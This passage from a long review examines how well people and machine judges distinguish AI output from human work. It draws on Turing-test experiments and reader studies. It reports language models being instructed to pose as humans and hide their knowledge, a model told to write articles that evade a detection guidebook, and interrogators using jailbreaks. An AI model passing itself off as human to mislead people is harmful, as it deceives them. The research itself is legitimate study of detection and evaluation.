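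Everyday understanding is harder to test in this way. A test item has to separate a machine that has grasped an idea from one that has learned a shortcut which usually gives the same answers. For letter series, the rule supplies such items. Hernández-Orallo admits that building the necessary subtleties into a machine judge is harder, though not impossible, for questions about how people behave or how objects fall. A judge without them might come across a revealing item by trial and error and fail to recognise it. People are poor judges too, since they attribute understanding to machines on very little evidence.

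### Work that people can still check

Hernández-Orallo observes that many people can recognise a good musician though they cannot play. He accepts that the cognitive-judge problem goes away when evaluating work is easier than doing it. This weakens the case for replacing human judges with machines, because people may then still be able to judge the answers of a machine that outperforms them.

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication, and it would even if the numbers were too long for any person to have found them. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Most computer scientists suspect, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. A pocket calculator can check the multiplication, so this kind of verification doesn't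 need a judge that learns.

How easy an answer is to check also depends on what it claims. A driver can follow a suggested route on a map to confirm that it reaches the destination, but has to compare it with the alternatives to confirm that no route is faster. A club player can check a forced checkmate in two moves by working through the replies, but the resource that Leela found is much harder to check. Critiques, debates between models and formal proofs are all meant to help a checker judge more of the work they could not have produced.

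The argument for replacing human judges applies to fewer tasks than its general wording suggests. It is strongest for claims that something is the best possible and for work whose faults are hard to see, such as a translated poem.

Being able to check an answer easily does not help much in identifying who or what produced it. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but they cannot tell from the correct product whether a person or a computer found the factors.

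### Checking the machine judge

For the remaining tasks, a machine judge would itself need checking. If people cannot tell whether an answer is right, they usually cannot tell whether the machine's verdict on it is right either, and a second machine judge would need checking too. Hernández-Orallo recognises part of this difficulty when he asks how anyone would evaluate the intelligence of the tester and the testee independently.

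People rely on instruments that outperform their senses. Nobody can feel a tenth of a degree, but anyone can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice and seeing whether it reads zero. A machine judge likewise needs to be tested on cases whose answers are known independently. A mathematician can plant an error in a sound proof and see whether the judge detects it, and a hospital can compare the judge's past verdicts with what later happened to the patients.

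This method can mislead because the items people can prepare may be easier than the ones they need the judge for. A judge that catches 98% of planted errors might catch far fewer of the errors a very strong machine makes by itself. Hernández-Orallo warns that AI systems can score well through shortcuts, like the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. Similarly, a machine judge might learn to approve long proofs if most of the sound proofs in its training material were long. It would then pass any check built from similar material.

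The judge may also share the maker's errors, particularly if both are language models trained on much the same text. As an invented example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and two machine judges each accept all the correct ones.

| | Judge with unrelated errors | Judge with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved, of 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Answers approved in all, of 1,000 | 910 | 960 |
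| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 1.1% | 6.3% |

Someone who cannot check the answers sees only the middle row, where the worse judge agrees with the model 96% of the time and the better one 91%. They could easily mistake shared errors for confirmation. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help much, because they would tend to approve the same wrong answers. Human experts trained in one tradition can share errors too, but that is a reason to choose judges with different backgrounds and does not justify using a judge that closely resembles the maker.

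By contrast, a judge built like the maker can have an advantage in identifying machine work, because it may estimate well how probable a text is as machine output. That estimate is half of the comparison that Chakraborty and colleagues' best judge makes, and it doesn't require checking whether anything in the text is true.

### Records of who made it and records of what is right

Identification has another advantage, which limits what Turing learning can prove. The researchers can tell the discriminator after every decision whether it was right, using only a record of who made what. Such records are easy to produce. For example, someone training a judge of machine stories can have a model write 10,000 of them and label every one correctly without reading any.

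When a task is beyond human ability, there is often no record of which answers are correct. To train a machine to judge legal arguments better than any lawyer, someone would have to label each argument as sound or unsound, and no lawyer could do so reliably. If lawyers supplied the labels anyway, the machine would learn to predict what lawyers think, including their mistakes. It might do this more consistently than any one lawyer and still have no way to discover that they were all mistaken.

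Hernández-Orallo's evidence therefore supports Turing testing much better than adversarial testing. Turing testing keeps the record of who made what and resembles the method that has already worked. Adversarial testing removes the genuine player, and with it that record, so the judge needs another standard of correctness. Some domains have one, such as the rules that determine a game's winner, whether patients fall ill, or the known rules that generate the C-test's series. Hernández-Orallo suggests that in route planning for several agents, a machine using measures of optimality could replace the experts who now score the plans. He also mentions literary translation and logo design as tasks that people usually evaluate, but nobody has an equivalent measure for these.

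A machine that is excellent at recognising machine-written legal arguments may be no help in deciding whether they are sound, because the two abilities come from different training records. Only the records for recognising machine writing are easy to make.

### The 2026 proposal to change the question

In 2000, French predicted that the Turing test would still be relevant when machines had vastly greater cognitive capacities than they did then. Hernández-Orallo now wants to move further from the test. In August 2026 he and six co-authors published "The next Turing tests" in *Science*. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary from an AI centre at Cambridge, they think the old preoccupation with human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. They would evaluate a system from three standpoints, which they call diversity,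 partnership and systemicity, instead of asking whether it can imitate, match or replace a person.

Diversity concerns whether a system has the right strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. It replaces the single scale on which machines reach and then pass the human level. This continues the 2020 paper, in which Hernández-Orallo wanted to place people and machines in a space with many dimensions.

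Partnership concerns how working with AI affects people, including whether it supports their thinking and creativity or leaves them over-reliant and less skilled. For an assisted judge, the long-term effect on their skill matters as well as whether the machine's help improves today's verdicts. An editor who consults a program about every manuscript may make better decisions this year but be unable to notice the program's mistakes in five years.

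Systemicity is about whether a use of AI benefits society as a whole, beyond its immediate performance or its value to one user. Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA* (2026) adds that the researchers want to estimate a system's benefits and risks before it is deployed, using test environments that simulate different scenarios.

Others also want to move away from tests based on imitation. *From Imitation to Insight*, by Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, describes a conference held in Cambridge 75 years after Turing's paper. Speakers there wanted tests of how well a model learns under constraints and of the processes behind its behaviour.

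The *Science* proposal avoids the ceiling, since a system's usefulness in a role isn't capped at the human level, but usefulness is still difficult to check. It may take years to find out whether a tool erodes its users' skills. A simulation can give an earlier answer only if someone has established that simulated people respond as real ones do, which can't be checked against a chess engine or an answer key.

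The proposal is also about how to measure AI, which teachers and chess arbiters do not have to do. A teacher may agree that imitating students is a poor measure of a machine's intelligence and still need to know whether a student wrote an essay.

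## Experiments with live questioning

Someone who can question a suspected machine has an advantage over someone reading a finished essay, because they can follow up an odd answer or try something unexpected. Live tests should therefore show how well judges can recognise machines when they have some control over the evidence, although most interrogators so far have been ordinary volunteers with a few minutes each.

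The largest of these tests was an online game with more than 1.5 million players, which Jannai and colleagues described in 2023. Each player chatted for two minutes with either another person or one of several language models instructed to behave like a particular kind of person. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against a bot. The models are now long out of date, and the figures are hard to interpret because they may partly reflect a habit of answering "human".

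Real people don't always pass as human in this kind of game either. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises another test with one partner at a time, in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and actual humans only 67% of the time.

In Turing's arrangement, the interrogator questions a person and a machine together and has to decide which is which. This avoids the problem of players who favour one answer, and it lets the interrogator compare the machine with a real person. That should make the machine easier to catch, and at first it did. Jones and Bergen (2026) note in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that interrogators caught older language models more than 90% of the time in such tests, including one reported by Temtsin and colleagues (2025) in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. Jones and Bergen's own experiments, first circulated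 as a preprint in 2025, had very different results.

### Five minutes with two witnesses

Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen, knew that one witness was a machine, and had up to five minutes to question them. The machine replied after a delay based on the length of the messages, so an instant answer could not give it away. At the end the interrogator decided which witness was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The median conversation had only eight messages, roughly four questions and four answers.

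Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, a 2024 model from Meta, each with and without a persona prompt. In both cases, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they gave it recent news and some facts that participants would share. The persona was an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven models, so their results reflect a good persona prompt rather than a typical one. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without the persona, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

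The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human. There were 1,023 games in all.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
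| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. On its own this would be a poor rule, because any machine could pass if the interrogators were bored and clicked at random. But interrogators rejected ELIZA in 77% of games, so they were evidently paying some attention. A machine can also pass too easily when it plays few games. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its 76 games against Prolific participants, which is not significantly below 50% but is weak evidence that they could not recognise it. The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much stronger, because its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups.

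A win rate of 73% also means that GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses were distinguishable. If interrogators had reversed every verdict in those games, they would have been right 73% of the time, though the same policy would have worked badly against ELIZA. The conversations contained evidence about which witness was human, but interrogators tended to draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) used transcripts from the same games to investigate whether a machine judge would interpret the evidence better.

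Jones and Bergen explain the high win rate by noting that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A machine can match that idea better than a randomly chosen student does. People also differ in how human they seem in a chat, so a machine can win most of its games by seeming more human than most of its opponents. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses, who had no character to play, might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had pretended to be introverted 19-year-olds who used slang.

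### What the interrogators asked

Few interrogators asked the kind of question that Turing had imagined. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, they made small talk about jobs or daily activities in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, tested its awareness of its situation (such as the weather or the look of the game on the screen) in 13%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One game could count in several categories.

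Interrogators were most often right when they wrote something strange, such as nonsense words or random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions. Both methods were rare, and the people who thought of them may have succeeded because they were good interrogators anyway. Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful.

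The failure of questions about experience counts against French's argument that a machine without a human life would give itself away. Jones and Bergen attribute the failure to how much people have written about being in love or feeling the wind on their face, which makes it easy for a model to imitate them. But nobody in this experiment tried French's method, which uses prepared questions and a comparison sample.

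The undergraduates were more accurate than the Prolific participants. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but that probably isn't the main reason, because they did better with every type of question except one. They may have benefited from being able to ask fellow students about campus life. Even so, they judged GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than another student, to be the human more than two-thirds of the time.

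Neither how much people said they knew about language models nor how often they used chatbots predicted accuracy in both groups. *Identity from the Outside* reports that experienced judges did better in earlier tests, so the evidence is mixed.

When interrogators explained their verdicts, they mentioned the witness's writing style in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Some could say only that a witness felt right. Verdicts were most often correct when interrogators cited how directly a witness dealt with questions or what the witness didn't know. One interrogator chose the human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

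### Superior knowledge as a cue

That interrogator was using the machine's superior knowledge as evidence. GPT-4.5 knows far more facts than a typical undergraduate, so a witness who cannot answer an easy factual question looks human. This cue is easy to use because a judge can notice that a witness has said "no idea" without verifying anything.

Admitting ignorance is a useful sign of a human only while machines rarely do it. About half of the 1,023 games were against machines without the persona, which weren't told to act like a particular ordinary person, and the accuracy figures for each reason appear to cover all the machines together. An interrogator who relied on this cue might do much worse against a model that could pretend not to know things. Turing expected a machine to hide its ability in the same way, by making deliberate arithmetic mistakes.

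Broadly, the persona made the models seem less knowledgeable and more fallible. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making human-like mistakes, not by showing how much they knew. GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% with the persona, as one would expect if hiding knowledge helps a machine pass.

However, the experiment does not show how much of the doubling came from hiding knowledge, because the persona also changed the model's apparent age, tone and vocabulary. Separating these effects would require giving two models the same slang and personality but letting only one answer every factual question it could. Since few interrogators tested knowledge and many judged by style, the change in style may have mattered more.

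ELIZA's results are another reason to doubt that knowledge decided most games. ELIZA is a very limited program with no knowledge of the world, yet its win rate was about the same as that of GPT-4o, a very capable model with the polite manner of an assistant. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

In most of these conversations, people could hardly have identified the machine by its superior knowledge, because they didn't ask questions that called for it and the persona discouraged the model from showing it unprompted.

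### Fifteen minutes and a newer model

Because five minutes is a short time to get to know two strangers, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 people from Prolific, in which every game lasted 15 minutes. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Interrogators chose it as the human in 89 of 150 games, or 59%. LLaMa with the persona was chosen in 56% of its games and ELIZA in 17%.

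The difference between 73% for GPT-4.5 and 59% for GPT-5 doesn't isolate the effect of the extra ten minutes, because the model also changed. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a better comparison because they were used in both versions. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% with the shorter limit to 56% with the longer one, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Interrogators therefore did better against both with more time, but a rough calculation suggests that chance alone would produce a difference as large as either about one time in ten. Within the 15-minute games, people who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

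More time may help interrogators a little, but it did not bring their accuracy up to 50% against either model. Extra text helps an ideal judge, but an interrogator who takes slang as a sign of a real person will become more certain of the wrong answer as the model uses more of it.

The evidence that GPT-5 seemed more human than people did is also weaker than its 59% suggests, because that result was only just significant after Jones and Bergen corrected for testing more than one model. The safer conclusion is that participants could not tell GPT-5 from a person, whether or not they found it more convincing.

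### The Finnish test

All of those interrogators wrote in English, the language with the most text for a model to learn from. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be harder for models because there is much less text to train on and the Finnish that people use with friends differs a good deal from the formal written language. Sociologists had also used imitation games to study whether outsiders can pass as members of a group, and even second-generation Finnish Somalis had difficulty passing as majority Finns. Before the experiment, the researchers preregistered their prediction that Finnish judges would identify the machine more often than chance.

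Thirty-six people completed the test in May 2026, each acting as judge in one game and as the human respondent in another. The judge's questions went to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, and both answers appeared together. Judges had to ask at least three questions and asked about five on average. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, though participants presumably spent some of that time answering another judge's questions and waiting for replies.

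The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to propose the instructions, rather than writing a persona themselves. It described an ordinary, fallible Finn and specified that seeming intelligent was not the aim. Bergen had said that the models in the American tests could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that required. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work it out when asked. The researchers also had the model match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible cue and may have made its task easier.

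The prediction failed, with 17 of the 36 final judgements correct (47%), 16 wrong (44%) and 3 undecided. The experiment was small, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from well below chance to nearly 70% correct, so Finnish judges might be as accurate as the players in the 2023 online game. The result counts against the idea that Finnish exposes the machine easily, but it doesn't show that judges have no ability to detect it.

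The judges also gave a verdict and a reason after each answer, for a total of 178 verdicts. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the verdicts by what the judge had relied on. The score in the table is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of verdicts, including undecided ones. Guessing gives a score of about 0, and a judge who is always right scores 1.

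| What the judge relied on | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known or supposed abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Contact with the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Language was a misleading cue. Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human in 23 verdicts, of which 2 were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. One judge asked what advice the respondents would give their 10-year-old selves. The first answered, in colloquial Finnish, not to worry so much about other people's opinions. The second recommended starting to exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge picked the first as the human because of a missing comma and an informal verb form,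 although the second answer was more specific.

In imitation games between people, language had been the most reliable cue, because outsiders often get the local way of speaking slightly wrong. The machine used good colloquial Finnish, and judges who didn't expect this took the machine for a person. Being able to recognise good colloquial Finnish didn't help them, because they were wrong about what machines can do.

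The evidence for the more successful methods is weaker. The advantage of looking for a personal self was small, and the advantage of thinking about the limits of language models fell just short of statistical significance. The two researchers also initially disagreed about how to classify 39% of the verdicts. Judges who had looked for a personal self were less confident in their final decision, so confidence was a poor guide to whether a judge had used a good method.

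Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience were among the least useful. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Finnish study, because they classified the questions, whereas that study classified the reasons for each verdict. In the example about the 10-year-old self, the question was personal, but the judge based the verdict on grammar. A personal question may help only if the judge pays attention to the content of the answer.

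### Experts, long sessions and people who know each other

The interrogators in these experiments were students, paid volunteers and people from a university's participant database. Jones and Bergen propose that future tests recruit experts in AI or psychology, last an hour or more, reward correct verdicts and let interrogators practise with feedback. In their own experiments, interrogators did not find out after a round whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn.

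No live test published so far in 2026 appears to have used AI experts as interrogators. There also seem to be no tests with hours of sustained questioning, and in August 2026 *Identity from the Outside* found almost no evidence from long interactions. The Finnish games took up to 100 minutes but usually contained only about five questions. A trained interrogator with plenty of time might therefore be able to reliably identify a model that fools most people in 15 minutes. The success of strange messages and jailbreaks is a modest reason to think so, although developers can train models to resist a method once it is well known.

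The models had also been instructed to pass as human, which most chatbots are not. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4o in 79% of games even though it had been told to convince them it was human, so people may recognise an undisguised chatbot fairly often. A fraudster, however, would disguise the chatbot and would not have to tell the victim that one of two witnesses was a machine. The disguise is also easier in text than in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested spoken dialogue, human judges were right about 73% of the time.

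Expertise in a subject might matter as much as expertise in AI. Segersven and Arminen (2025), in *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, ran a Turing test among rock climbers. As Segersven and Henttonen summarise it, the model was fluent in climbers' slang and knew the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French expected this kind of weakness, and it took people with climbing experience to notice it. The test predates ChatGPT 5.2, so a newer model might do better.

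A judge can also be an expert on one person. In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), people compared written replies from a real person and from models imitating that person. Five strangers chose one model's replies significantly more often than the real ones, while seven acquaintances chose the real ones most often. Unlike the strangers, the acquaintances could judge whether a reply sounded like their friend, not just whether it sounded human.

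Wellyanto and colleagues tried a similar comparison live, in chats of up to ten minutes. They built a system from ten years of one author's messages and asked that author's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds, but guessing would produce a result at least that far from half, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The rules also barred the most obvious method, asking about something only the questioner and the author would know.

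## Experiments with readers of finished texts

A teacher reading an essay or an editor reading a manuscript usually cannot question whoever wrote it, so they have to judge from the text and what they already know. Experimenters have tested readers who know the subject, readers who know literature and readers who know how language models write. Familiarity with machine writing has helped most.

### Readers of fiction and poetry

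Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University reported in their preprint *Bot or not* that readers give better ratings to stories labelled as human-written. They also asked people to identify a story's author, using three stories by professional writers and three that ChatGPT wrote to match. Each of 1,682 adults read and rated one of the six, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement.

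Two further groups each read one human story and one machine story and had to say which was which. TVN24's *Nie odróżniali tekstów AI od tych napisanych przez ludzi* reports that 39.93% of answers were right in a group of 424 people and 51.97% in a group of 481. The second figure is what one would expect from guessing, but the first is much too low. If 424 people guessed, a result so far from half would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments. The percentage doesn't match a whole number of people out of 424, so the researchers may have left out some answers, but 40% would be consistent with guessing only in a group of fewer than about 100.

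Press reports disagree on whether the 40% result was below chance. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says it was, while TVN24 implies that neither result differed from chance. The preprint's phrase "no better than chance" fits both results but doesn't show that one group was wrong more often than right.

The 40% may reflect the particular stories more than readers' general ability. With only three pairs of stories, one machine story that happened to seem very human could lower the figure, however many people read it. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) illustrates the problem. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges chose which of two opinion pieces a human had written, without knowing that all the writers had used the same chatbot. Tabach had warned some of the writers that an AI detector would check their work, and the judges picked those writers' pieces 54.13% of the time. This is statistically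 significant if every choice is treated as independent. Yet both groups of writers had copied nearly everything from the chatbot, and Tabach found no measurable difference in style between them. He concludes that the judges noticed something his measurements missed. But the experiment had only 41 pieces, so a few that happened to sound human could also explain the result.

In the Villanova experiments, people who described themselves as experienced with AI identified the stories more accurately, but those who described themselves as knowledgeable about fiction did not. Weisberg suggested that experience with AI helped readers notice frequent dashes and sentences of the form "not only X but also Y". Both kinds of expertise were self-reported, though, and people may report how often they use a chatbot more accurately than how well they read.

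Ordinary readers have had similar trouble with poetry. In 2024, when language models were much weaker than they are now, Porter and Machery reported that readers were right about who wrote a poem 46.6% of the time. A little evidence suggests that experts do better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) systematically reviews 30 experiments, including one by Holyoak in which two expert poets both correctly identified the machine's poem. But two people are too few to settle much, since both would be right by luck one time in four if each had only two poems to choose between.

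Ordinary readers sometimes do better than guessing. Ramos also lists a study by Szabó and colleagues in which 576 Hungarian-speaking adults correctly identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time.

### What trained writers notice

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) describes the experiment behind the University of Michigan's report on the imitation of real authors. That report described experts coming round to machine writing. The experiment asked readers what they preferred, not who had written it, but the details suggest that trained writers perceive something in machine prose that most readers overlook.

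People with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American degree in creative writing, wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Three language models from 2024 did the same from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works. Readers saw a human and a machine passage side by side, without labels, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were 28 people with MFA training, who never judged their own passages, and 516 other college-educated people.

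Chakrabarty and colleagues report most results as odds ratios. Converted into the share of choices that went to the machine, they look like this:

| | Trained writers | Other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, model with instructions only | about 27% | about 57% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Match to the author's style, model with instructions only | about 29% | about 51% |
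| Match to the author's style, fine-tuned model | 74% | 80% |

The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than the other readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their judgements of the quality of passages written from instructions scored 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the other readers.

The more confident an automatic detector was that a machine had written a passage, the less often the trained writers chose it. This link was much weaker among other readers. The number of clichés partly explained it, and it mostly disappeared after fine-tuning, when the model largely avoided clichés. The trained writers may therefore have had useful evidence about who or what wrote a passage, even though nobody asked them to use it.

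Fiction also has cues at the level of plot. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether narrative choices alone, without word choice or sentence structure, distinguish machine stories from human ones. It covered more than 50,000 machine stories. According to 404 Media's summary, *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, machine stories explained their themes too much and kept to one tidy plot, while human stories had more morally ambiguous choices and a more complicated order of events. Many human writers also like a tidy plot, so these cues may be little help to a person reading a single story.

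### Quality as a misleading cue

Weisberg noticed something similar in the Villanova stories. The message was usually explicit in the machine versions, whereas readers of the human versions had to work it out from what the characters said and did. She thinks this made the machine's stories easier to read, which could help explain why people liked them. If so, readers could have used the over-explanation to identify the machine's stories, but those who assumed that the better story must be the human one would have chosen wrongly because of it.

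If 60% of readers prefer the machine's story in a pair, and every reader names their favourite as the human one, only 40% will be right, which is the figure from the first Villanova group. This example doesn't show that those readers reasoned in this way. The Villanova ratings came from other people, who had read only one story each.

Two observations make the explanation plausible. According to Weisberg, people assume that creative writing requires human qualities such as an understanding of emotion, so they underestimate what AI can do. In several of the studies of personal statements and academic papers that Ramos reviewed, evaluators often mistook machine texts for human ones and also judged them better.

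Readers may rate a text more highly because they believe a human wrote it. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes this bias as very hard to remove. To find out whether quality misleads readers, an experimenter would need to vary the quality of machine texts and then ask readers who wrote them. Chakrabarty and colleagues varied the quality but didn't ask readers who wrote the texts.

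Their figures imply that trained writers who assumed the better text was human would have been right about 73% of the time when the model had only instructions, but 42% of the time after fine-tuning. Other readers would have been right about 43% and 30% of the time. Literary taste can therefore help a reader identify machine writing as long as the machine writes worse by the reader's standards. Once it writes better, even a reader with excellent taste will do worse by assuming the better text is human than by guessing.

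### Readers who know the subject

Knowing the subject of a text helps less than one might expect. The table shows the main results for specialists in Ramos's review of studies from 2025 and 2026.

| Readers | Number | What they read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University lecturers | 63 | Passages like those in German theses | Recognised 57% of machine texts and 64% of human texts |
| Psychologists and psychotherapists | 45 | Replies to readers' questions about mental health | No reliable difference from guessing |
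| Medical students and doctors | 128 | Examination questions on medical imaging | Not above chance |
| Oral and facial surgeons | 20 | Research papers of about 2,500 words | 54% correct |
| Medical school admissions staff | 17 | Applicants' personal statements | 56% correct |
| Shoulder and elbow surgeons | 8 | Research abstracts | Had difficulty telling them apart |
| Athletes and coaches | 6 | Half-marathon training plans | 67% correct, but even coaches often unsure |
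| Raters for a physical therapy course | 2 | Applicants' personal statements | 97% and 99% correct |

Seventeen of the 30 studies in the review, with 2,285 participants, reported no confidence that people could recognise machine work better than chance, while six, with 916 participants, reported that they could. The other seven drew no clear conclusion. The review covers images and voices as well as text, and people did best with voices.

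When a study has only a few readers, their failure to beat chance is weak evidence that they can't recognise machine work. Ramos calculates uncertainty from the number of people, not the number of decisions they made. If eight surgeons are right half of the time, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 78%, so they could be quite good or quite bad judges. Counting people is sensible because one surgeon's decisions resemble one another, but it means many of these studies could not have detected a moderate ability.

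In a study by Fiedler and Döpke, lecturers recognised machine-written texts slightly better than chance, but they also mistook 36% of the human-written texts for machine work. If machines had written one text in ten, only about 15% of the lecturers' accusations would be correct. A lecturer with these error rates should not accuse a student based on reading alone.

Subject knowledge helps so little partly because it mainly lets a reader check the content. A surgeon may notice that an abstract describes an impossible operation, but current models make such mistakes less often, and people make mistakes too.

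Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) recruited 69 experts in machine learning for *LLM or Human?*, which used abstracts from papers in that field written before ChatGPT appeared. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, wrote a second version of each abstract from the full paper and a third by editing the original. Participants who had to guess how much the model had contributed could not do so reliably, although they felt confident. All the participants had used language models, and about 71% said that they understood them well or in depth.

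The task was also difficult because abstracts are short and formulaic, and an edited abstract has no single author. Even so, people can evidently understand how a language model works without knowing how it writes. The same participants rated the edited abstracts highest and the fully machine-written ones lowest, so they could perceive some differences between the versions.

The two raters for the physical therapy course in a study by Goodman and colleagues are the clearest exception among the specialists. They were almost always right and almost always agreed with each other. Perhaps they had read enough applications to know what real applicants write, or the machine's statements resembled one another. Two raters are too few to show whether others could do the same.

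### Readers who know how machines write

The strongest evidence that people can identify machine writing comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. Five readers judged 300 English non-fiction articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one.

Half of the articles came from eight American publications, including the *New York Times* and *Scientific American*. For each of these articles, the researchers gave a language model the title, subtitle and approximate length and asked it to write an article of its own, so that readers couldn't use the topic as a cue. The articles came in five batches of 60, each half human and half machine. Readers didn't see the titles. They labelled each article as human or machine, rated their confidence, marked the passages that had influenced them and wrote a paragraph of explanation.

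The researchers began with five freelancers. Four of them either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing, though one of the four used chatbots every day for other tasks. These four caught 56.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth freelancer edited machine text daily and was nearly always right.

The researchers then recruited ten more people who had professional experience of writing or editing and often used language models, and tested them on five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of the first batch. Four of them reached the required 90% and joined the successful freelancer on the panel. Six of the ten recruits didn't qualify despite their experience, though some may have been unlucky, since five hard articles make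 a short test. Still, the panel's score is closer to an upper limit for selected readers than to what an employer should expect from any editor who uses ChatGPT.

Each batch had 30 machine-written articles and 30 human-written ones. The first batch was used in selecting the panel, so the panel's scores on it are inflated. The other four batches, with 240 articles, were a fair test. The table shows the majority vote and the weakest individual result in each batch.

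| Machine articles by | Caught by the vote | Human articles wrongly flagged by the vote | Fewest caught by one reader | Most human articles wrongly flagged by one reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 26 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 0 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, with each sentence then paraphrased | 30 | 0 | 26 | 3 |
| o1-pro | 29 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| o1-pro, with instructions to avoid known cues | 30 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

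OpenAI released o1-pro during the experiments, so it was new to the readers. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues paid the panel to list the cues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told the model to write articles that would deceive someone who followed the guidebook. The panel's vote was still right every time, though the readers became less confident.

Vocabulary was the most common cue, mentioned in 53% of the panel's explanations. The readers knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also mentioned sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%). Machine articles often listed things in threes and quoted experts who all spoke alike. In the first two batches, roughly two-thirds of the machine articles contained the name Emily or Sarah, but only one reader noticed.

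The four less successful readers in the first batch used some of the same features but misinterpreted them. They treated any unusual word as a sign of a machine, whereas the panel looked for particular words. They also expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the reverse was true. They attributed neutral prose to AI, so they mistook many journalists' articles for machine work. Their confidence averaged 4.0 out of 5, not far below the panel's 4.4 on the same articles.

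Success with earlier models could also mislead a reader. A copyeditor on the panel who used ChatGPT daily caught every Claude article, but only 5 of the 30 by o1-pro and none when o1-pro had instructions to avoid known cues. The copyeditor had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. The Finnish judges who trusted colloquial language made much the same mistake.

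### Why the results differ

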